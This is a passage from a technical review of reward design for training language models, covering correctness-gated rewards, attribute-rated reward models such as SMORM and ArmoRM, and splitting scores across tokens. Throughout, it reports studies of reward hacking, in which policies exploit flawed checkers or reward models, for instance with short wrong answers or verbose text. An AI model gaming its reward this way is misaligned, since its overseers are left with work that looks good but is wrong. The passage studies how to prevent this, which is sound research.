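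The usual alternative is to lower the weight on the easy reward, but Li and colleagues explain why this can fail in GRPO. Suppose a group contains four answers to a hard problem, all wrong and only one short. If the reward for brevity is 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO normalises these to about +1.73 for the short answer and −0.58 for the others, the same values it would produce if the reward for brevity were 1, so lowering the weight has no effect in such cases.

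Another test used a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost nothing but negative answers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 was safe in this test but not in the brevity test. Taking the minimum of the two rewards did not reliably help either. In the brevity test, it gave a correct but long answer the same zero as a wrong one, and the policy went back to short guesses.

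In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested essentially the same rule with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens and found a smaller benefit. Their 7-billion-parameter model started at 55.4% on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. Training with GRPO on the sum of correctness and brevity lowered this to 50.2%. Counting brevity only for correct answers, so that the policy could no longer gain reward from short wrong ones, raised it to 53.3%, but accuracy did not rise on any of the other four benchmarks. The rule worked better with their own algorithm, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. AIME accuracy then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so accuracy and brevity still conflicted.

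*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a similar case in which an agent's summed reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that tuning the reward weights only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses a stricter design that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. It then sorts correct answers into bands by length, with bands of shorter answers first, and uses a learned reward model to order the answers within each band. If each band covered 500 tokens, correct answers of 620 and 900 tokens would share a band, and their reward scores would determine their order. Both would rank above a correct answer of 1,100 tokens, whatever its reward score. This reverses ALaRM's order because the learned overall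 score now has the lowest priority, so a policy that exploits it gains only a better place among correct answers of similar length.

### What if the deciding score is wrong?

A strict condition is less useful when the policy rarely meets it. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the sub-scores never count and the policy gets no help. ALaRM avoids this because the overall score still separates answers below the threshold. *VeriGate* (2026) instead uses scores for individual reasoning steps, but only when the correctness check gives the policy nothing to learn from. This led to much less exploitation than using the step scores as the whole reward, though on those problems the correctness check does not constrain the step scores.

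The larger risk is that the deciding score can be fooled. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a flawed checker and models whose answers sometimes fooled it even before training. In one set of small training runs, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. These runs had no sub-scores, but a rule that counted sub-scores only for accepted answers would have counted them for nearly every wrong answer by the end. Even good tests don't fully prevent this. Fan and colleagues note that code based on flawed reasoning sometimes passes its tests, and the reasoning score then counts.

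The choice of deciding score therefore matters more than the exact form of the rule. Lai and colleagues took the overall score as given. Li and colleagues propose a way to choose it. They train briefly on each reward alone, measure how far the policy moves from its starting point, and use the reward that moves it least as the deciding score. They reason that a shortcut usually looks very unlike the starting model's normal answers, so a policy that finds one moves a long way. In their experiments, this method always selected correctness. In mathematics, the easier rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

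The method depends on shortcuts being rare at the start, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change from the starting model does not guarantee a good reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 39% of the starting model's answers were wrong but accepted by the checker. A policy could learn to give more such answers without changing much, so this test might lead the method to rely on the flawed checker.

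## How is one model trained on both preferences and attribute scores?

The designs so far mostly combined scores from separate models. A single network can also learn to produce all the scores, so that training it to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness or verbosity changes how it scores whole answers. In the main test of this idea, the overall score became harder to exploit even when the policy's reward excluded the attribute scores.

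### Predicting ratings instead of choices

A preference label shows which answer was preferred, but not which qualities made it better. The reward model has to infer these from patterns across many pairs, and according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), some of the patterns it learns are spurious. *Attribute regression* instead trains the model to predict annotators' ratings of each answer on several qualities. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings. If an answer has a 4 for correctness and a 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3 and 1.5, the loss is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

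Good ratings are expensive. For *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA project, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators to rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and the team and its contractor threw out about half of the annotations. Annotators' agreement was 0.79 out of a possible 1 for helpfulness, but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity.

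The five attributes are far from independent checks. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so their ratings carried nearly the same information. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues give two reasons for predicting ratings. A model trained only on preferences may treat length as quality, while one that must also predict verbosity can learn to distinguish them. Ratings also have a fixed scale, so unlike Bradley–Terry scores, they can be compared across prompts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) noted in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that regression and Bradley–Terry training need data in different formats, which had prevented a fair comparison of how well they work overall.

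HelpSteer2 computed a single reward as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, ignoring the other two attributes, and used it to train a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy's rating on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by a judge, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. HelpSteer2 suggests that the training prompts may have contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of this test. If so, the drop was a side effect of training and not exploitation of the correctness score.

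### ArmoRM and ODIN

Joint training builds on two designs from 2024. Both used models that are now old, so their scores matter less than their methods.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) described ArmoRM, which replaced hand-set attribute weights with learned ones. The team froze an existing 8-billion-parameter preference model and fitted a layer on top that predicted scores for 19 attributes. A small gating network then used the prompt to give each attribute a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The team trained this network on preference pairs so that the weighted total would favour the preferred answer. The network might put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that invites dangerous advice, for example, and on helpfulness for a mathematics problem. Since the weights depend only on the prompt,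 a policy can't change them by what it writes.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing each multiple to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. The correlation can return if a policy's answers differ from those in that dataset.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM reached 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the preference model it was built on. The team hoped that a reward people could inspect would help prevent exploitation, but they didn't train a policy against it. Later work, such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), still uses the 19-attribute data. Other developers have stayed with preferences alone, as in the 72-billion-parameter reward model of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

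*ODIN* (2024), by a team from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, trained a reward model with two output layers, or *heads*, on one shared network. The model was trained to predict people's preferences from the sum of the two heads' scores. An extra loss pushed one head's score to correlate with the answer's length and the other's not to. During reinforcement learning, the team used only the second head.

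This cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, the model chose it 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. The team compared the trained policies at similar answer lengths because GPT-4, which served as a judge, also favours long answers. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the policies trained with ODIN.

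### One network with two kinds of head

Zhang and colleagues presented the fullest version of joint training at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM) has a preference head, which outputs one overall score, and an attribute head, which outputs a score for each rated quality. Both are simple weighted sums of the features that the shared network computes from a prompt and an answer. The training loss adds the two losses already described:

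$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_s(x, y_w) - r_s(x, y_l)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_k(x', y') - a_k\big)^2$$

Here $r_s$ is the preference score, $r_k$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$, and $a_k$ is the annotators' rating. The rated answer $y'$ does not have to belong to a preference pair. Both parts of the loss update the shared network. This is the main difference from ArmoRM, whose network was already frozen when the attribute ratings were used.

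After training, Zhang and colleagues' model can score an answer using the preference head alone (SMORM-F), the average of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or the average of both heads (SMORM-M).

### The exploitation test

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues built every reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, which they also used as the policy. The preference pairs came from Skywork80K, and the ratings used to train the attribute head came from HelpSteer2. They kept only rated answers that also appeared in the preference pairs, so the ratings added labels but no new text.

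The policy then answered prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback, with 20,000 used for PPO training and 1,000 held out for evaluation. PPO ran without a KL penalty. A separate test used best-of-*n* sampling with *n* up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. A 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on all of Unified-Feedback provided the reference score. The reference model had therefore been trained on the same kind of prompts as those in the test, unlike the proxies.

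One of the competing models was GRM, introduced by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM also has a second head on a shared network, but this head is trained to generate the preferred answers, to stop preference training from damaging what the network learned as a language model.

ODIN's reference score rose a little under best-of-*n* but fell during PPO, so removing length bias was not enough. GRM's reference score rose during PPO but fell under best-of-*n* as *n* grew. With the plain preference model, PPO produced longer and more complex answers that the reference model did not rate highly.

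Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. This pair beat both ODIN and GRM, and its reference score rose steadily. Under best-of-*n*, however, it did worse than the plain preference model alone because the attribute model was weak, and adding a poor score to a better one can lower the quality of the selected answers. In another experiment, an attribute model built from Gemma-2B-it and HelpSteer2 averaged only 55.8% on RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%.

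SMORM had the highest reference scores in both tests, and the preference head alone did about as well as both heads together.

SMORM's protection against exploitation was less clear with larger reward models. When Zhang and colleagues built the models from Mistral-7B, neither the plain preference model nor GRM showed clear exploitation on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still scored higher.

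When the preference pairs also came from Unified-Feedback, the reference scores of the plain model and GRM rose and then fell during PPO, while SMORM's kept rising. The GRM result conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, who found a steady rise in a very similar test. GRM may depend heavily on training details, or the two teams may have run it differently.

GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, provided the best check on the answers themselves. It compared policies on 500 prompts and preferred the one trained with SMORM's preference head to the one trained with a plain preference model in 75.7% of cases, and the reverse in 23.8%. Against GRM, the split was 69.5% to 30.1%. The prompts came from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the 40,000 pairs used to train these reward models, so the comparison did not test performance on unfamiliar material. GPT-4o was also told to consider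 depth and level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

### How well do the heads score answers?

Joint training also made both heads more accurate on fixed pairs of answers, and the attribute head gained most. With Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 preference pairs, the attribute head's average score rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark.

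Zhang and colleagues traced part of this gain to less noise in the style scores. Some RM-Bench pairs differ in a key piece of information but not in style, so both answers should get about the same complexity score. When the attribute model was trained alone, the difference in complexity scores varied more from pair to pair than the difference in helpfulness scores (variances of 1.29 and 0.83). Joint training reduced the variances to 0.11 and 0.62, so chance differences in style scores decided fewer comparisons.

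SMORM's preference head also improved, scoring 77.8% on RewardBench with Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, compared with 68.5% for a plain preference model. Its lead over GRM is doubtful. The comparison table gives GRM at most 76.4% in this setting, but Yang and colleagues had reported between 77.8% and 78.6%, which equals or beats SMORM.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. The smaller model did better on ordinary chat (95.0% to 91.3%) but worse on safety and reasoning. It had also trained on 40,000 preference pairs that the larger model had not seen, and it weighted the attributes with a gating network like ArmoRM's. A 7-billion-parameter SMORM trained on the same data but using a plain average scored 79.9%, so the learned weights seem to have added about nine points. The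 result is good for a small model, but it depends on more than the shared network, and it doesn't measure exploitation.

### A floor under the attribute scores

To explain why the preference head worked so well alone, Zhang and colleagues proved that a high preference score implies a minimum average attribute score. For any prompt and answer,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x, y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

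where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that depend on the training data and the network's features. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an answer with a preference score of 6 must have an average attribute score of at least 2.

The proof relies on both heads being weighted sums of the same features. After rescaling the features, it splits each attribute's weights into a part in the same direction as the preference head's weights and a remainder perpendicular to them. The aligned part's contribution rises with the preference score, and the average strength of that part across the attributes gives $c$. The remainder can raise or lower the attribute scores, but only by a limited amount if the features are bounded, and that limit gives $\varepsilon$. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss, on the grounds that both give weights pointing in the same direction, which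 is not true for all data.

The floor rises with the preference score only if $c$ is positive, which requires the attribute ratings, taken together, to correlate positively with the preference score on the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because annotators usually prefer answers that are better in several ways. The HelpSteer2 ratings support this argument, since the other four attributes all correlate positively with helpfulness, though verbosity barely does.

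However, the theorem guarantees only that a higher preference score raises the floor on the average attribute score, and the average itself could still be lower. With the constants above, an answer with a preference score of 4 has a floor of 1 and an answer with a score of 6 has a floor of 2, but their actual averages could be 3 and 2. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate either constant for a trained model, so the floor could be too low to matter.

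The floor also applies to a plain average, which allows compensation. Take two answers with these ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Long and half right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

The worse answer has the higher average because complexity and verbosity count as much as correctness. A policy could stay above a floor of 2.8 by writing long, elaborate answers that are often wrong.

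### Does the correlation survive training?

A correlation in the training data can disappear once a policy is optimized for high scores, as the link between length and quality can. The inequality would still hold for the policy's answers, because it covers every answer with bounded features, but it concerns the attribute scores the model predicts, not the ratings people would give. Since both heads use the same features, they can make the same mistakes. If odd phrasing inflates a feature that both heads reward, the preference score and the predicted attribute scores rise together while real quality falls.

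The only direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the five attributes during PPO. When the plain preference model supplied the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. The positive correlation between preference and quality in ordinary data therefore did not prevent these declines. When SMORM's preference head supplied the reward, all five attributes rose.

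This result favours SMORM, but the attribute scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares a network with the reward being optimised. The rise in verbosity is also not clearly an improvement. The reference score also rose, which is better evidence because that score came from another model. A stronger test would be to have people rate the policy's answers at several points in training, then check whether the preference score still tracked their ratings.

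The theorem also can't explain why SMORM resisted exploitation better than a plain preference model. The proof takes the network's features as given and does not use the fact that attribute ratings helped shape them. If someone trained a plain preference model, froze it and then fitted an attribute head, as in ArmoRM, that model would also have a floor under the same assumptions. Joint training might raise the floor, but the theorem does not show this.

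A second theorem does concern joint training. If there is enough data and the attributes correlate with overall preference, training both heads together gives each a lower expected error than training it alone, because the ratings carry extra information about the shared network. This fits the accuracy results, but a model with low average error can still score rare answers far too high, and a policy learns to find those answers.

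### Why was the preference head enough?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training on attribute ratings made exploitation harder mainly by changing which features the network learned. They had originally argued that several attributes make exploitation harder because a policy has to do well on all of them at once. But when the preference head alone supplied the reward, the policy had only one score to raise, and adding the attribute scores brought little further benefit.

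There is a plausible reason for this. A reward model normally starts as a language model, and according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), its reward head can pick up and amplify features unrelated to people's preferences. If the network must also predict correctness and verbosity separately, it has to represent them as different things, and the preference head can then learn how much each one matters.

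Results from GRM support part of this explanation. GRM's second head generates text and uses no attribute ratings. With 40,000 training pairs, adding this head raised accuracy on an unfamiliar set of comparisons from 70.3% to 78.7%, while SMORM's preference head reached 77.4% on the same set. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network any useful second task. But GRM did worse than SMORM in the exploitation tests, which suggests that the ratings add something that text generation does not.

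*reward-lens* (2026) compared the internals of ArmoRM and a single-score reward model. In the single-score model, the preference between two answers formed consistently late, about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it formed earlier on average, and the depth varied much more between pairs of answers. However, training on attribute ratings never changed ArmoRM's network, so this difference can't show what joint training does.

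If the ratings do help by shaping the network, developers can train on them and leave attribute scores out of the reward, so the policy cannot exploit those scores directly. Developers would still need to limit the ratings' influence on training. When Zhang and colleagues weighted the attribute loss ten times as heavily as the preference loss, the preference head became slightly less accurate than a plain preference model. They did not train a version with shuffled ratings, which would show how much of the benefit depends on what the ratings measure.

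## Does dividing one score among sentences and tokens change what can be exploited?

The finer scores described so far needed extra information, such as marked errors, attribute ratings or a test of correctness. Another approach needs only the single score from an ordinary reward model, which it divides among the sentences or tokens of the answer. This can make learning faster and steadier. But if the parts always add up to the original score, the same answers still score highest, including any that do so only because of a flaw in the reward model.

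### Why one score at the end teaches slowly

Suppose a 200-token answer receives a score of 6. A few tokens may have earned most of it and others may have lowered it, but the score alone doesn't show which, so PPO has to learn that from many answers. Until its predictions of the remaining reward are good, training tends to make every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the bad ones.

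Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained GPT-2, a small and old model, to write positive film reviews of set lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With one score at the end, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and runs often lost a good policy they had already found. Spreading the reward over the tokens kept training stable at every length. Even an equal split worked, though it adds no information about which tokens matter. The team did not tune the settings much, so ordinary RLHF might have worked better with more tuning.

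### Three ways to divide a score

Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), divides the score among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token when it computes the final score. The team averaged the weights in the last layer and rescaled them to sum to 1 over the answer, so a token with a weight of 0.1 in an answer scoring 6 receives 0.6. The reward model already computes these weights, so using them adds almost no computation. But the weights are never negative, so even the worst token in a high-scoring answer can't receive a penalty.

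*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward model's score among an answer's tokens, phrases or sentences using Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. The reward model scores the answer with various parts blanked out, and each part's share is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose a two-sentence answer scores 6, its first sentence alone scores 4, and its second alone scores 0. Each sentence's Shapley share is the average of what it contributes when added first and when added second. The first sentence contributes 4 or 6, so its share is 5. The second contributes 0 or 2, so its share is 1. Shapley shares always add up to the full score, and they can be negative. In one film review, Cao and colleagues' method gave the word "moving" 4.0 points, while the phrase "disturbing to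 sit through" lost points overall.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so the team used an approximation that treats groups of parts as blocks. Even with this approximation, training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise took 48 GPU hours per 1,000 steps when the parts were tokens, and 7 when they were phrases.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide an answer's score among its sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence. They argue that people judge claims and sentences, so a noisy score for a whole answer can't support precise judgements about tokens.

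In the first stage, they delete one word from a sentence, in up to three different ways, and record how the answer's score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) change. From this they estimate a direction for each sentence, meaning the change in its embedding that would most affect the score. A sentence's utility, $u_i$, measures how well its direction agrees with a weighted sum of all the sentences' directions. A rule based on Nash bargaining, another idea from game theory, sets the weights so that one sentence doesn't take nearly everything. If the answer's score is $R$, sentence $i$ receives

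$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, R$$

In the second stage, a small network reads the model's internal representation of each token and outputs a positive number, $\alpha_{s,t}$, for token $t$ of sentence $s$. With $R^{(s)}$ for the sentence's reward, the token receives

$$r_{s,t} = R^{(s)}\, \frac{\alpha_{s,t}}{\sum_k \alpha_{s,k}}$$

If the answer scores 6 and its three sentences have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the sentences receive 3, 2 and 1 points. If the first sentence has three tokens with values of 4, 1 and 1, the tokens receive 2, 0.5 and 0.5 of its 3 points. The small network learns alongside the policy, without labels showing which tokens matter.

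Since the utilities are always positive, this method, like ABC, can't penalize one part of a response when the whole response has a positive score. In the earlier answer about cooked rice, the false explanation would receive a share of any positive score, whereas Wu and colleagues gave it a reward of −0.2.

### Why the best-scoring answer stays the same

In all three designs, the token rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ add up to the reward model's score for the answer. With the KL penalty included, the total is therefore

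$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary RLHF reward, which doesn't depend on how the score is divided. Each answer's total stays the same, so each policy's average total does too, and the same policy still has the highest average. Cao and colleagues use this argument to prove their result for SCAR.

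Dividing a score among sentences and tokens also leaves any exploit in place. Suppose a reward model gives 8 to a confident wrong answer and 6 to a correct one. Dividing these scores into 3 + 3 + 2 and 1 + 4 + 1 leaves the wrong answer ahead by 2 points. This argument doesn't apply when each sentence or reasoning step is scored separately, because those scores add up to a new total.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) made a similar point in a classic reinforcement learning paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked when extra rewards can guide a learner without changing what it should end up doing. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns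 2 and a step back loses only 1, so a bicycle that keeps going round can eventually earn more than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had seen this in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state $s$ a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and to make the bonus for moving to state $s'$ a difference in potential:

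$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually set to 1 for text. A step back now loses whatever the step forward gained. If every ending has the same potential, the bonuses add up to the same amount on every route from a given start. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of bonus never changes the best policy, and that any other kind may change it unless one knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with different estimates of future reward.

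For a language model, the state is the text so far, and a natural potential is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer. *RED* (2024) gives each token the change in this score that it causes. Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward did the same for each sentence. Their factuality reward was more like the bonus in the bicycle example, since each correct sentence added 0.5 that was never subtracted later.

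### Where training departs from the proof

The proof identifies the best policy, but training may not find it. One reason is that PPO credits a token only with the reward that arrives from that point on. This works if later tokens can't change earlier rewards. But attention and Shapley shares depend on the whole answer, so a later sentence can change an earlier one's share, and PPO leaves that change out of the later sentence's credit.

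In the two-sentence example, the second sentence raised the score from 4 to 6 but received only 1 point, because the other point went to the first sentence. If a different second sentence scored 1 alone and 5.5 together with the first, its Shapley share would be 1.25. PPO would then favour it, even though the whole answer would score half a point less. *RED* avoids this because it would give the original second sentence 2 points and the alternative 1.5. Chan and colleagues present ABC as potential-based shaping, but their potential also depends on the finished answer, so ABC has the same problem.

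S2T-RLHF departs further from the proof, because its implementation never pays out the token rewards. It calculates one advantage for the whole answer, $A$, which is the score minus the score that PPO expected, and then adjusts it for each token:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the score, $\bar{w}$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip limits extreme values. Without the clip, the multipliers in each answer average 1, so the average advantage stays the same. Chen and colleagues say this leaves PPO's objective unchanged, but the updates no longer follow that objective exactly.

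For example, suppose a phrase appears equally often in answers with advantages of +2 and −3. The average advantage is −0.5, so training should make the phrase rarer. But if its multiplier is 2 in the good answers and 0.5 in the bad ones, the adjusted advantages are +4 and −1.5, and training makes the phrase more common. Clipping the multipliers can limit this distortion, but then they no longer average exactly 1.

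These departures can change which answers a policy learns to write, but they don't correct the reward model, which still scores the same answers too highly.

### Faster learning can also reach an exploit sooner

Dividing the same total score differently can produce policies that earn very different rewards. In Cao and colleagues' summarisation test, the average reward was 1.60 with one score at the end, 1.68 with an equal split and 4.35 with SCAR. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, rated SCAR's summaries above those from ordinary RLHF in 61.2% of comparisons. On general instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose only from 6.93 to 7.31, and GPT-4 Turbo rated SCAR's answers higher in 56.3% of comparisons.

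On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's highest average reward in fewer than half as many steps. With a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, an outside judge preferred ABC's answers 69.3% of the time.

In these tests, higher reward brought better answers. But the reference scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments peaked and then fell, and a method that learns faster may pass that peak sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation could worsen reward hacking. They saw no sign that ABC did so, but say they had not explored the question fully.

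Both teams also found that dividing the score gave more reward at a given KL divergence. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements are genuine. However, the reward in this comparison is the proxy score, and a policy that exploits a flaw close to its starting point would also gain a lot of reward for little KL divergence. Distinguishing genuine improvement from exploitation requires a reference score.

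### Sentences, tokens or both?

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using scores from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They compared ordinary whole-answer training with three ways of dividing the score: among sentences only, with equal shares for the tokens in each sentence; among tokens only, with equal shares for each sentence; and among both sentences and tokens, which is the full method.

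In the plotted results, the full method ended with the highest reward and the highest KL divergence, followed by token-only, sentence-only and whole-answer training. Any stronger optimiser would produce more reward at more KL divergence, whether or not it was exploiting the reward model.

The averages over three training runs give a slightly different order. The table shows the KL divergence near the end of training and how much PPO's objective changed between consecutive logged points, which Chen and colleagues use to measure instability.

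| Division | Late KL divergence | Early change in objective | Late change in objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole answer) | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.0113 | 0.0111 |
| Sentence only | 0.0062 ± 0.0019 | 0.0013 | 0.0087 |
| Token only | 0.0090 ± 0.0026 | 0.0062 | 0.0095 |
| Sentence and token | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |

Here token-only training moved furthest from the starting model, but the difference between it and the full method is well within the spread. The full method had the steadiest objective, but the spreads for those figures (0.013 to 0.034) are larger than the figures themselves. The large early advantage over whole-answer training had also shrunk to about a third by the end.

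Comparisons of the answers are more informative about quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won about 53% of comparisons with whole-answer training and lost 36.5%, and it won about 48% against SCAR and lost 43.1%. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave it smaller leads, at 51.1% to 39.5% against whole-answer training and 45.8% to 44.1% against SCAR. The lead over whole-answer training was larger in a test with Qwen3-4B and a different training reward model, at 56.8% to 29.8%.

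Most of this gain remained without the bargaining stage. In an ablation, token-only training beat whole-answer training by 51.4% to 38.8%, almost as clearly as the full method did (53.3% to 38.3%). Sentence-only training won by 48.5% to 39.1%. The full method raised the time per training step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds, compared with 27.0 seconds for SCAR. Most of the added time came from deleting words to estimate each sentence's influence.

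Token-only division did worse when Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate from its normal value of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 5, 8 and 10 × 10⁻⁶, models trained this way drifted from the starting model fastest during the first 500 steps, and their rewards swung more. Models trained with whole-answer or sentence-only rewards generally drifted least. In one illustrative run at the highest rate, the rewards for both ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while their KL divergence kept rising. The full method avoided this collapse. Chen and colleagues attribute the instability to noise from the reward model, which fine division concentrates on a few tokens and large updates then amplify.

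This instability differs from exploitation because the trained reward itself fell. A more stable method could exploit a flawed reward model more reliably. Chen and colleagues did not track a reference score through training, so their results can't show whether dividing the score changed the point at which quality starts to fall. They acknowledge that dividing the score can't correct a reward model that gives high scores to undesirable answers.

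### Learning sentence scores changes the total

A different design trains the reward model itself to score sentences. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, did this using only people's preferences between whole answers. Their model gives a running score, $g$, at the end of each sentence, and a sentence's score is the change since the previous one. The answer's score is a weighted sum:

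$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big[g(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - g(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\big]$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th sentence. An attention layer learns to set the weights $w_i$, and the model trains on the totals with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving an ordinary whole-answer reward model.

Suppose the running score starts at 0 and, after each of three sentences, reaches 2, 5 and 4 in one answer and 1, 1 and 4 in another. Each sentence's score is the change in the running score, so the sentence scores are +2, +3 and −1 in the first answer and +1, 0 and +3 in the second. With equal weights, the answers tie. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1.7. Unequal weights can therefore change which answer scores best and which exploits work.

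On RewardBench, this model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a whole-answer model the team trained on the same data. The team then trained 3-billion-parameter policies and used DeepSeek-V3 as an outside judge to compare them. The policy trained on sentence scores won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on whole-answer scores. After correcting for answer length, its win rate fell to 51.4%, close to a tie.

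To separate the effect of the new total from the effect of dividing it, the team also trained a policy on only the sum of the sentence scores. The policy trained on separate sentence scores beat this one in 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after the length correction, so dividing the same total helped a little.

The other comparison used an ordinary reward model and rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the model's score, much as *RED* does for tokens. The policy trained with the sentence-level model won 76.5% of comparisons with the policy trained this way, or 59.5% after the length correction. In theory, dividing the score like this has the same best policy as whole-answer training, yet it seems to have done much worse. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's errors on unfinished answers, since it was trained to score only complete ones. SCAR has a similar weakness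 because it relies on scores for answers with parts missing.

The sentence-level model may also be exploitable in a way that an ordinary reward model is not. Its sentence weights, unlike ArmoRM's weights, depend on the answer, and they sum to at most 1, so a large weight on one sentence leaves less for the others. A policy could learn to follow a poor sentence with text that reduces the poor sentence's weight. Qiu and colleagues did not test for this or track a reference score during training.

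## In theory, do more components leave a policy less to exploit or more?

Dividing a single score among sentences does not remove its errors. Adding scores brings in new information, but also new errors. Some theoretical arguments imply that adding scores makes a reward harder to exploit, and others imply the opposite, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what goes wrong.

### Errors that cancel

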